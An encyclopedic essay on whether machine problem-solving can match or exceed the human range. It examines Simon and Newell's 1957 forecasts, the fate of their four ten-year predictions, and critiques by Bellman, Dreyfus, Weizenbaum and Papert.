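# Whether machine problem-solving is bounded by the range of human problem-solving

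## The 1957 forecast and what the question asks

Artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that require intelligence when people do them. Much of the field has studied problem-solving since it began in the 1950s. How far machine problem-solving will reach compared with human problem-solving remains unsettled. Machines might always solve fewer problems than people, or they might come to solve exactly the same problems, those and more, or a set that only partly overlaps with the human one. One of the earliest published forecasts, from 1957, fails to separate several distinctions on which the answer depends.

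### The speech

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, gave the banquet address at the national meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to decisions such as how much a factory should produce and in what order. Simon had prepared the address with Allen Newell of the Carnegie Institute of Technology and the Rand Corporation, a research institute in California. The journal *Operations Research* published the text early in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The ten-page paper opens with some history, including, according to the University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*, the work of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century.

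Simon's argument, which the economics blog Conversable Economist reprints at length, starts by dividing problems into two classes. Well-structured problems are those that people can state explicitly and in numbers, and can solve by a known and feasible procedure. All other problems are ill-structured, and Simon gave three reasons a problem might be. Its variables may be words or symbols, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy. Its goal may be vague, as when someone judges the quality of a school system. Or nobody may have a computational procedure for it, which Simon thought was true of most practical problems. He told operations researchers that their field had so far done more for the production-scheduling clerk than for the vice-president.

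By 1957, on his account, researchers had begun to program computers to attack ill-structured problems with heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides a search for a solution without guaranteeing one. *The Use of Heuristic Programming in Management Science*, a survey of such work, describes heuristics as principles that on average reduce the amount of search. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein trace Newell's use of the idea to the mathematician George Pólya, with whom he had studied, and Simon's to his own earlier work on how people with limited time and knowledge settle for options that are good enough.

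Simon warned his listeners that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen had written one that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. A computer at one manufacturer designed small electric motors from customers' specifications, another machine played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC, at the University of Illinois, composed music in the counterpoint of Palestrina, and a judge Simon trusted found it interesting.

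The program Simon relied on most was the Logic Theorist, which he had built with Newell and their colleague J. C. Shaw to find proofs of theorems in logic. It worked by trial and error, comparing its current expression with the target expression and choosing steps that reduced the difference. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a hostile review of the field, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) credited it with proving 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. Dreyfus added that a program by Wang had proved all 52 in under five minutes without any heuristics. Once a quick and certain procedure existed, those theorems had lost one of the features that make a problem ill-structured, though the theorems themselves had not changed. The border between Simon's well-structured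 and ill-structured problems therefore depends on what people know and what their computers can do.

On this basis Simon made four predictions, each for the next ten years:

1. A digital computer would hold the world chess championship, unless the rules kept machines out.
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value.
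4. Most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or qualitative statements about what such programs are like.

(Some quotations of the fourth prediction, the one on Conversable Economist among them, break off after "qualitative statements". That leaves a claim which almost any theory would satisfy. Dreyfus gives it in full, as do Gigerenzer and Goldstein.)

In a summary accompanying the list, Simon said that the world now contained machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He said their abilities would grow rapidly until, "in a visible future", the range of problems "they can handle" would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

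### Reading the sentence

Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts of many early forecasts in his work for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found it unclear what Simon meant by this. He noted that Simon gave no explicit timeline for it, though because it appeared alongside the ten-year predictions, he thought Simon probably expected highly general systems within a few decades. That seems a fair reading of the tone. But the ten-year limit applies only to the four predictions, and "visible future" has no date, so nothing that happened or failed to happen by 1967 could refute the larger claim.

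"Handle" is a weaker verb than "solve". To solve a problem is to find an answer that meets its conditions, whereas an executive handles a personnel question by producing something workable before the next meeting. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, the mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to speak of machines that think, learn and create without carefully defining those terms. Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to humans. Their reply did not cover "handle", but by natural extension a machine handles a problem if it does what would count as handling it in a person, which for some problems is a low standard.

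Taken literally, the range "to which the human mind has been applied" covers every problem people have worked on, including the many they failed to solve. One of these is squaring the circle. For over two thousand years, geometers tried to construct a square equal in area to a given circle using only a ruler and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved a result about the number pi which implies that no such construction exists. If "handle" meant "solve", Simon's forecast would have required machines to do the impossible. Either "handle" also covers work that ends in failure or in a proof of impossibility, or Simon was speaking loosely. The second seems more likely, since he was speaking at a banquet.

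The literal reading also leaves out problems that people could solve but have never thought to pose, and it differs from the set of problems people have actually solved. Simon cannot have meant that set as a limit, because his second prediction, that a computer would prove an important new theorem, requires solving a problem no person has solved.

"Coextensive" is the strictest word in the sentence, since it means covering exactly the same set of problems. But Simon said that the machines' abilities would grow "until" the ranges matched, which leaves open whether the growth stops there. Later writers can quote him whether or not they think the human range is a limit for machines, but his wording gives little support to either view.

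The chess prediction also raises the question of whether greater skill counts as greater range. The answer depends on how much of the standard of success is included in the statement of the problem. People already play chess, so if the problem is "play chess", a machine that beats the champion is more skilful than any person but hasn't added to the range of problems that it or anyone else can handle. The same machine may well have added to that range if the problem is "beat the strongest human player in a long match". Comparing the two ranges therefore requires a definition of a problem.

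### What a problem is

Newell and Simon defined what it means to state and solve a problem in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, printed in 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. To state a problem, they wrote, is to designate a test that picks out solutions and a generator that produces candidates. To solve it is to produce, with the generator, a candidate that passes the test. They meant this partly as an answer to a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks how anyone can look for a thing without already knowing what it is. On their account, a person can have a test for solutions without yet having a solution.

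A chess puzzle that asks White to force mate in two moves fits the definition. The rules are the generator, since they determine every legal first move. The test is whether White can answer each possible Black reply with checkmate, which anyone who knows the rules can recognise. If every position allows about thirty moves, the solver has roughly 30 × 30 × 30, or 27,000, lines to examine. Newell and Simon write the general case as B^D, where B is the number of branches at each step and D is the number of steps. On the same assumption, a whole game of eighty single moves would have 30^80 lines, a number with 119 digits.

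Those two figures show the difference between a problem that is solvable in principle and one that is feasible. Chess is solvable in principle. It is finite if the rules for draws apply, so a machine with unlimited time and memory could work through every line and play perfectly. A problem is feasible if a solver can finish it with the time, memory and energy actually available. The mate in two is easily feasible, but a complete search of the game is hopeless. Newell and Simon were interested in feasible problems. Every real solver, "in computer or man", as they put it, has scarce resources relative to the situations it meets.

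Such a solver uses heuristic search instead of examining everything. It builds candidates step by step, mostly by altering earlier ones, and uses rules of thumb to decide which to pursue. Newell and Simon illustrate the value of good rules with the equation AX + B = CX + D. One could try numbers for X until one of them fitted. A better generator compares the equation with the form the answer must take, "X = something", and reaches that form without any wrong steps by subtracting CX and then B from both sides and dividing by A − C. Chess programs of the time searched trees of up to a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred because they picked the right ones. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure the amount of intelligence.

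In 1957 Simon used the sick-leave policy to show that the variables of a problem may be words, which was awkward for a discipline that worked with numbers. Under this definition, words are no obstacle, because a generator can produce them, and shuffling the clauses of old policies would supply plenty of candidate drafts. But the problem lacks a test. An executive can check that a draft is lawful and that the firm can pay for it. It will take a winter or two to learn whether the policy keeps people with influenza at home without encouraging healthy staff to stay home too, and the staff and the finance director may never agree on how much each of those things matters. Without an agreed test, nobody can say that a draft solves the problem, whether a person or a machine wrote it. People stop when they have a draft they can live with, and "handle" is a good word for that. Setting a test is a large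 part of the work, and until someone does it, the question whether a machine can *solve* the same problem has no definite answer.

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. It learns to predict text, most of it written by people, and developers usually train it further on particular tasks. In Newell and Simon's terms, it is first of all a generator. When asked for a sick-leave policy, it will produce a draft piece by piece, but learning to predict text does not by itself give it a test of whether the policy is good.

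In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and a training procedure adjusts it towards those that score well. The score takes the place of the test. In chess, the rules already supply the score. For a sick-leave policy, somebody has to supply it, for instance by asking people to rate drafts. The system then learns to produce what the raters like, which may not be what the firm needed.

### Four ways the ranges could compare

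A problem is human-only if people can solve it and machines cannot, and machine-only if machines can solve it and people cannot. The relation between the human and machine ranges depends on which of these groups contain any problems.

| Relation of machine range to human range | Human-only problems | Machine-only problems |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Some | None |
| Equal (coextensive) | None | None |
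| Larger | None | Some |
| Crossing | Some | Some |

Candidates are not hard to find for a fixed date. In 1976, when Newell and Simon's lecture appeared, both people and machines could prove the elementary theorems of *Principia Mathematica*. Only people could draft a passable sick-leave policy. A machine could go through a million branches of a chess tree during one game, which a person playing alone could not do. Newell and Simon remarked that no existing system, "man or machine", had a way to generate a strategy guaranteed to win at chess, so that task lay outside both ranges. If these examples are right, the two ranges overlapped in 1976 but neither contained the other.

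The four relations require very different amounts of evidence. One good example is enough to show that a group of problems has a member, but no number of examples can show that a group is empty. Two examples, one human-only problem and one machine-only problem, are therefore enough to show that the ranges cross. Establishing the relation Simon forecast requires showing that there are no problems of either kind, which observation alone cannot do. Evidence is even harder to find when the question is what machines could do in principle. A human-only problem is then one that no machine could ever solve, and showing that a problem is of this kind requires a proof or a strong argument about machines in general, not just the failure of every machine built so far.

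### Which problems count as human, and which humans

Suppose a machine proves a conjecture that mathematicians posed and then failed for fifty years to prove. Whether this puts machines ahead of people or level with them depends on what "human range" means.

On a literal reading of Simon's words, the human range is the set of problems people have addressed. By that definition the machine has not left the range, because mathematicians had been working on this problem for half a century. Any problem that a person gives a machine is already in the range. A machine could get outside it only by posing a problem that no person had considered, and only until someone took an interest in that problem. Solving famous open problems, however many, would therefore not show that the machine range is larger.

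If the human range is the set of problems people have already solved, machines have gone beyond it. This reading makes it easiest to claim that machines have passed people, and perhaps for that reason it is the least interesting, since mathematicians also go beyond that set whenever they prove something new.

The proof settles very little about the remaining possibility, the set of problems people *could* solve, because somebody might have found it in the fifty-first year. To show that the conjecture was beyond human reach, someone would have to argue from the limits of human minds and specify how much time and paper people get. The view that the two ranges are the same rests on the fact that a patient person with unlimited time and paper could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand. A person with a working lifetime and a reasonable amount of paper could not do this for every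 program.

"Human" is also ambiguous, since it can mean one person or people collectively. Simon presumably meant people collectively when he spoke of "the human mind", because nobody is at once a chess champion, a research mathematician, a composer and an author of psychological theories. One player could not work through a million chess positions in an afternoon, but ten thousand players could finish in under three and a half hours if each took a hundred positions and spent two minutes on each. A problem that only a machine can solve when the comparison is with one person can therefore be one that humans can also solve when enough of them share the work.

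Tools widen the human range further, but counting computers among them makes the comparison pointless. Few people would deny a mathematician pencil and paper. But if computers are allowed too, any problem a machine solves at someone's request also counts as solved by a person with a tool, so no such problem can be machine-only by definition. For the comparison to have more than one possible result, the human side has to exclude the machines being compared. It can still include a library, a slide rule or a few thousand colleagues, and each addition makes the range that machines would have to exceed a little larger.

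## How historians and philosophers have read the early forecasts

Simon's sentence about the range of problems gave no date, so later writers have mostly judged it by the four ten-year predictions printed beside it. Critics dismiss the larger claim by citing the predictions that missed, and defenders support it by citing the later successes. Both arguments depend on which predictions came true, and that is less clear-cut than most accounts suggest.

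### What became of the four predictions

When the ten years ran out in November 1967, none of the four had come true.

Chess is the clearest case. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in New York. A spectator recalled in Communications of the ACM that Kasparov won the first game and lost his confidence when he lost the second. According to Scientific American, no machine had beaten a reigning champion over six games before, and Kasparov was among those who accused IBM of cheating. The win came almost forty years after the speech and thirty after the deadline.

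People soon disputed whether the machine's win fulfilled the forecast. On an internet discussion list that October, Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, noted that no major chess body had recognised the match as a title contest. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, objected that IBM had tuned the machine to beat one man and that it would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds. That objection lost its force in 2006, when Deep Fritz, a program anyone could buy, beat the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

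Simon was plainly forecasting how well machines would play, and everyone reads him that way, although he had added "unless the rules bar it from competition". World championship events admit only people, so read literally, his exception always applied and the prediction could not fail. As a forecast of how well machines would play, it was badly wrong. Dreyfus reports that the program Simon built with Newell and Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Hans Berliner, a strong player who became a computer scientist, recalled on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page that he had laughed at the forecast because he saw nothing in the program that resembled even master play.

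The theorem prediction is harder to score because it depends on what "discover", "important" and "new" mean. The early claims for it were weak. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program of 1959 proved, without drawing any extra lines, that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. W. R. Ashby, a leading figure in the field, wrote that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that historians attribute it to Pappus, around 300 AD. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen.

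Better candidates came nine and twenty-nine years after the deadline. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. That theorem is important, but the two mathematicians designed the proof and used a computer to check well over a thousand cases. In 1996 a program by William McCune settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, and found the proof without step-by-step guidance. Herbert Robbins had posed the question, though, so the program discovered a proof but not a theorem. Simon used the word "discovery" more broadly. According to *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (1991), a review of his memoir, he wrote to Bertrand Russell in 1956 that the Logic Theorist's proofs of theorems already in *Principia Mathematica* involved genuine "discovery". By that standard, the 1996 result qualifies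 except for its date, provided one thinks the Robbins problem is important.

Simon did not say how many critics had to approve of a computer's music, or whether they could know who had written it. In the 1990s David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence wrote pieces in the style of Bach that some listeners mistook for Bach's own, while other musicians dismissed them as pastiche. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism*, a blog post from early 2019, credits Simon and Newell with one success out of four, for chess. It gives them no credit for music because nobody seemed to listen to what computers composed. But Simon had proposed a test of critical approval rather than popularity, and whether computers have passed it depends on which critics one asks.

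Gigerenzer and Goldstein traced how the psychology prediction fared in the laboratories. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller favoured the new approach, had still run no simulations of thinking by 1969. Its computer was in use for 83 hours in an average week of 1965–66, and staff spent 56 of those on debugging and maintenance. In Simon's own department, most of the younger psychologists "did not become believers", as he later put it. In the late 1970s, when personal computers reached the laboratories, psychologists widely came to treat thinking as a kind of computation. Simon's general picture had prevailed, but this falls short of the prediction, because a psychologist can believe that the mind computes and still publish a theory that is neither a program nor a statement about one.

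### Any work a man can do

Simon made a bolder forecast in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. He wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work a man can do", as quoted in the entry *simon-1965* in AGIRecord, an online register of AI predictions.

This forecast is easier to test than the 1957 sentence about range because it gives a date, 1985, and covers "any work", manual as well as mental. One job that people could do in 1985 and machines could not is enough to refute it. The forecast implies that machines would be able to solve every problem people solve as work, but it leaves open whether they might do more.

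Simon told a business club in New York that a college professor was much easier to automate than a bulldozer operator, according to Staples (1983), who wrote up the talk for a computer magazine in *Computer Intelligence*. He thought that building a machine that could look around a room and count the people in it was at the frontier of robotics or beyond it. In *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential*, a lecture from around 1985, Simon explained that eyes, ears and limbs are the product of some 400 million years of evolution, while the parts of the brain that people use for abstract thought are a couple of million years old. He considered those parts slow, crude and therefore easier to imitate. He admitted that this difference in difficulty had surprised the field.

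The 1965 forecast therefore failed on its author's own evidence. However, he thought machines could eventually drive bulldozers. He attributed the difficulty to pattern recognition and the design of mechanical limbs, and he expected steady progress on both.

### Altered quotations

Many readers have seen these forecasts only in altered form. The abstract of the 1958 paper calls its content a joint product of Simon and Newell and quotes Genesis to explain the arrangement: "The voice is Jacob's voice, but the hands are the hands of Esau." Dreyfus nevertheless credited the forecasts to Simon alone, as did The New York Times (2001) in its obituary of Simon, which also put Deep Blue's victory in the previous year. Berliner moved the speech to 1956 and called it a presidential address. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, a list for students, leaves out the exception about the rules of chess.

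These errors hardly affect the verdict on chess, but crediting Simon alone leaves out Newell's view of the larger claim. In the mid-1970s Newell told Pamela McCorduck, who was writing a history of the field, that machines would "just keep on getting smarter and smarter" and leave little for people to do. She reports the remark in her memoir, *This Could Be Important*. By then, at least, Newell did not expect machines to stop at the human range, although he and Simon had used the word "coextensive."

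### Bellman and Dreyfus on the optimists

The first published criticism came within months. Richard Bellman, a Rand Corporation mathematician who had invented a widely used method for planning decisions in stages, wrote to *Operations Research* in March 1958. His *Letter to the Editor* (1958) offers the "Principle of Optimism", "Never make negative predictions", to anyone who hopes to be a prophet with honour in his own time and country.

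The joke works because an undated forecast that machines will do something can never be proved wrong, whereas a single machine can disprove a forecast that none ever will. Bellman aimed it at the four dated predictions, which did take a risk, but it fits the undated sentence about range much better. Simon and Newell replied, also in a *Letter to the Editor* (1958), and sorted his complaints into claims that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Only the first was about whether the predictions were true, and neither side could settle that in 1958.

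Dreyfus, who had seven more years of results to examine, opened his 1965 report with the speech and then checked progress in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He conceded that it was too early for a definitive test, and hoped that the field would meet in November 1967 to compare its vision with reality. In the meantime, he found a recurring pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty.

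Dreyfus's account of computer chess is largely a history of announcements. In 1955 Newell wrote that nobody could predict whether the mechanisms he was proposing for a chess program would work. By 1958 he, Shaw and Simon had a chess program that was not fully debugged. Based on that program and the Logic Theorist, they declared that "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would be enough to give the power needed for their predictions about theorems and music. A year later the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle game. Dreyfus found that in 1965 no chess program could play even at amateur level.

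Machine translation followed a similar course. Researchers had built a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and over the next ten years five American government agencies spent about $16 million on the subject. Dreyfus quotes Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had surveyed the work. Bar-Hillel thought that researchers had solved many problems quickly and concluded that a working system was close, when they had solved only the easiest problems.

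Bar-Hillel's diagnosis is the most useful part of the record for judging the claim about range. It explains that predicted dates slip because forecasters who extrapolate from the first successes are relying on a sample of easy problems. But it doesn't show whether the remaining problems are impossible for machines or only harder. Inferring a permanent limit from slow progress requires a separate reason why machines cannot solve the rest. Dreyfus saw this and offered a theory that people process information in ways no digital computer can. That theory needs its own support, because the list of machine failures cannot establish it. Chess, for example, was one of the most embarrassing failures on that list in 1965 but is no longer a failure.

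The missed predictions damage Simon and Newell's authority as forecasters. Simon and Newell based the claim about range and the ten-year predictions on the same handful of programs. If those programs were a poor guide to the next ten years, they were also a poor guide to the more distant future. A reader who had believed the claim about range only because Simon and Newell did lost that reason in 1967, but did not gain a reason to think the claim false.

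### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, attacked the claim about range directly in a 1983 review for *The New York Review of Books*. The book he reviewed, *The Fifth Generation* by Edward Feigenbaum and McCorduck, described a Japanese project to build computers that would reason and understand written language. Weizenbaum quoted Simon and Newell's sentence as an earlier boast of the same sort and called the ambition just as "absurd" as it had been twenty-five years before.

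He misquoted it slightly. He dated it to 1958, the year it was printed, and changed "a visible future" to "the visible future", which sounds more like a definite period. He also wrote that machines would "solve" the problems to which people had applied their minds, where Simon had said "handle". His version is a stronger promise than the original and easier to call absurd.

The review contains little argument for the word "absurd" beyond a point about standards. Weizenbaum wrote that, by the standards Simon and Newell evidently held, not much remained to be done. But he thought the prospects for anything like full success were very dim if "judgment", "reason" and "understanding" keep their usual meanings. Simon and Newell had told Bellman that they, too, were using words as people apply them to humans. Both sides claimed ordinary usage, but they disagreed about whether performing the task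 is enough for the words to apply.

Weizenbaum made his fuller case in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He was dismayed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated treatment. In the book he argued that people ought not to give certain tasks to computers, whether or not computers can be made to perform them. His examples included the work of judges and therapists, which he thought called for wisdom and for an understanding that comes only from living a human life.

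Strictly speaking, a claim about what people should delegate to machines has no bearing on what machines can do. A state could forbid machine judges even if their verdicts were excellent. For some problems, though, the two questions are hard to separate. *The Fifth Generation* promised a robot for the elderly that would never tire of hearing the same family stories and would mean it when it asked to hear more. Weizenbaum replied that its makers would have programmed it to lie.

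Whether such a robot solves the problem of loneliness depends on the test. The robot might well pass if the old man only has to say he feels less lonely. But if he needs to be heard by someone who understands him, a machine that understands nothing fails, however good its replies, as does a person who only pretends to listen. Most of Weizenbaum's human-only problems are of this second kind, in which a solution depends partly on the solver's identity or inner life. Setting the test that way is partly a moral choice, which progress in engineering will not settle.

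### The view that only the dates were wrong

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give the most forgiving of the widely read verdicts in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook. They call "visible future" vague, and say the chess and theorem predictions came true, or approximately true, within forty years instead of ten. They blame Simon's overconfidence on how well early programs did on simple examples, much as Bar-Hillel had explained overconfidence about machine translation. Conversable Economist published a similar view in 2020. Many of the problems had proved harder than Simon and Newell thought, which did not make the predictions "necessarily incorrect", but machines were still far from the range Simon had described.

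Deep Blue's success, though late, is some evidence for the larger claim, because it showed that a machine could beat the best human player, which some people had doubted. How strong that evidence is depends on how typical chess is. The two predictions that Russell and Norvig score are the ones with a ready-made test, since the rules of chess determine who has won and a mathematician can check a proof. Simon's speech was mainly about problems that lack such a test, like the executive's sick-leave policy, and winning at chess is weak evidence about those, whether it happens in 1967 or 1997.

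How the machine won also matters, because a prediction can come true for reasons other than the forecaster's, and its success then gives little support to whatever else he inferred from those reasons. Simon had argued from heuristics, which cut down the search. In his lecture of around 1985 he estimated that a grandmaster recognises at least 50,000 patterns on the board, and he described the strongest programs as using speed to make up for the chess knowledge they lacked. Deep Blue took this much further and examined about 200 million positions a second. Simon might not have accepted this account of Deep Blue as relying on speed. *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) discusses the match for a computing magazine. Its introduction mentions IBM's reluctance to talk about the "knowledge" in Deep Blue, and also that Simon and Munakata expected powerful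 applications to come from it.

Simon never recanted his predictions. In September 1998 the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask where he had published the one about chess. Simon replied that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that in the equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). "Some people never seem to learn," he added. He did not explain how he had scored them, and they are hard to call highly successful without ignoring the words "within ten years", which he had put into every one.

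His statements from the 1980s are more careful. He told the business club that he could see "no discernible limits" to the range of things computers could be programmed to do, though the rate of change in robotics had been "exaggerated a little bit". In the lecture he said that AI would gradually come to cover all of human cognition. He said applications had been slow to appear partly because memory had been small and expensive. He also said sceptics had made it harder to raise money and attract good graduate students, and that researchers had spent time arguing with them when they could have been writing programs. He did not think hardware had held back the ideas themselves, which he said were limited mainly by researchers' imaginations.

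So Simon kept the claim about range and gave up the timetable. His position is consistent, and some of his reasons for the delay are plausible, but it has the weakness that Bellman had joked about. Even McCorduck, who liked and admired Simon, recalls in the "Herbert Simon" chapter of *This Could Be Important* that he accounted for the missed predictions "not entirely convincingly" when she interviewed him for her history. Her verdict on the 1965 forecast is "not in twenty years; not in fifty".

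Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that in each period doubters deny machines whichever mental ability seems problematic at the time. They denied machines purpose in the 1940s and intelligence in the 1950s. By the 1960s, when programs were solving problems, some people said that machines would never really learn. Newell warned readers that he was a partisan, but the pattern he described is real and counts heavily against confident lists of what machines will never do. It is weaker evidence that machines will eventually acquire every human mental ability. The abilities they acquired first may have been the easier ones, and generalizing from those would then repeat the sampling error that Bar-Hillel found among the optimists.

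### Reviews of many forecasts

Simon's predictions are famous partly because they failed so visibly. That makes them a poor sample for judging forecasting in general, so some researchers have collected larger ones. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years from the time of the prediction, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. Simon's 1965 prediction of twenty years falls in the middle of that range.

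Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh followed this in 2014 with *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They sorted predictions by type, since a claim about a date needs different evidence from a claim about what is possible, and examined five well-known cases, including Dreyfus's critique and the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name. They concluded that experts were generally overconfident, that explicit models did better than expert judgement, and that expert judgement about dates was poor. The finding about dates applies to pessimists as much as to optimists, so it gives no reason to trust forecasts of later dates more than forecasts of earlier ones.

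Muehlhauser put the peak of the hype between 1956 and about 1973, but thought that later writers commonly exaggerate the hype in the best-known predictions. He found that few experts after 1973 discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier disappointments. He suggested that the early optimism came partly from some AI scientists' belief that it might be relatively easy to learn how the human mind works.

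Simon shared that belief. He told his audience in 1957 that research was already "dissolving the mystery" of how people solve ill-structured problems, so he expected programs to show intuition and insight. The missed dates are much stronger evidence against this plan to reach the human range by copying human methods than against reaching it by some other method, as Deep Blue did in chess.

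## The view that machines will fall short of the human range

The missed forecasts are not evidence that machines will always fall short of people. Anyone who holds that view has to name a problem that people can solve and explain why no machine ever will. Most defenders have looked for such a problem in everyday life, so "human range" here means the problems that ordinary people solve, such as following a conversation or noticing what matters in an unfamiliar situation.

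### Descartes's universal instrument

René Descartes published the best-known early version of this view in 1637, in his *Discourse on the Method*. He accepted that machines might do many things as well as people or better, but thought they would certainly fail at others. In a passage Dreyfus quotes, Descartes called reason a "universal instrument" that people can use in all sorts of situations, and said that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought it "morally impossible", meaning practically impossible, for one machine to hold enough arrangements for everything that happens in life.

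Descartes's description fit the machines he knew. Some gardens of his time had statues that moved when a visitor stepped on a hidden plate, and a craftsman who wanted one of them to strike the hours as well would have had to build it a second mechanism. A computer needs only a new program for a new task, but his argument still holds if every new kind of situation needs its own program. A short program for addition, however, correctly adds numbers that nobody has added before, because one rule covers all the cases. Descartes's argument works only if everyday life has no such rules, or has too many for anyone to write down.

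Descartes could explain why people escape the limit, because he believed that reason belongs to an immaterial soul, but Dreyfus could not use that explanation. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), an angry reply by an MIT mathematician, quotes a follow-up paper in which Dreyfus granted that the brain is an information-processing device that produces intelligent behaviour. Dreyfus claimed only that one kind of device, the digital computer, cannot produce such behaviour.

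### What Dreyfus thought people do differently

A digital computer works on separate items of information, each with one definite value. Dreyfus thought that people also process information in three other ways, and he found signs of them where the programs of 1965 had got stuck.

Dreyfus called one of these fringe consciousness. Simon had published the spoken thoughts of a chess player, who began with "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended" before working through moves and replies. Dreyfus asked how the player had found the undefended rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a player considers far fewer than a hundred positions before moving, and Dreyfus thought this was too few to allow for checking every piece and its possible defenders. He concluded that the rest of the board had drawn the player's attention to the rook without the player examining the board item by item,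 much as someone looking for a friend in a crowd is vaguely aware of the other faces.

People can also tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned its way through logic problems by solving a simplified version first. They sorted its twelve rules into eight that made large changes to an expression and four that made small changes, which the simplified version ignored. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had done this sorting before the program began. In his view, the sorting was the step that needed insight, and the machine only carried out the remaining search.

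Dreyfus called the last ability ambiguity tolerance. "Stand near me" may mean pressing close when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, and staying within a mile when one scientist says it to another at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Listeners make the phrase only as precise as the occasion requires. Dreyfus took a harder example from Bar-Hillel, who had surveyed machine translation. When Little John finally finds his toy box and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen", readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to work this out. He called the idea of giving the computer a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical", since the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite.

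### Three arguments and Papert's replies

These observations show at most that people worked differently from the programs of 1965. To establish a permanent limit, Dreyfus argued that any attempt to match people at everyday problems with a digital program would be self-defeating.

Dreyfus illustrated his argument from the infinity of facts with a horse race. A bettor usually looks at the horse's age, jockey and past performance, and Dreyfus conceded that a machine with those facts might do better than the average handicapper. But sometimes another fact decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight the jockey just had with the owner. A machine could never finish examining every fact that might matter, and if it ignored some in advance, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Dreyfus thought people avoid this dilemma because they keep the endless supply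 of facts on the fringe of consciousness.

Papert agreed that a finite machine cannot examine infinitely many facts, but replied that people can't either. Anyone who is not superhumanly quick-witted and well informed will sometimes do worse than somebody else. The argument rules out machine intelligence only if intelligence means never missing a relevant fact, a standard that people also fail. It does not rule out ordinary competence in machines. This reply refutes the claim of impossibility, but in the example people were still much better than the programs of the time at finding the few facts worth considering when time was short.

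Dreyfus's second argument is a regress. Before a search can start on an ill-structured problem, someone has to decide which facts and operations matter. A planning program that makes this decision needs a way to tell what is essential. Unless a programmer supplies one, another program has to find it, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people stop the regress because they have needs. A person may feel only that something is wrong, and learn what he wanted when he finds what makes the feeling go away.

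Papert has no separate reply to the regress. His closest answer is that recognising the essential takes knowledge, and he asks whether a program plays chess badly because it is a computer or "because it is an ignorant computer". He proposed comparing programs with people who know about as little, such as beginners at chess, and said that the computer wins under those rules. But this does not explain where a machine would get the knowledge if nobody wrote it in. Learning is part of the answer, because training can enable a system to pick out what matters without a programmer spelling it out. Somebody still has to choose the examples or the score, even if nobody writes the rules, so Dreyfus could fairly say that a human being is still structuring the problem.

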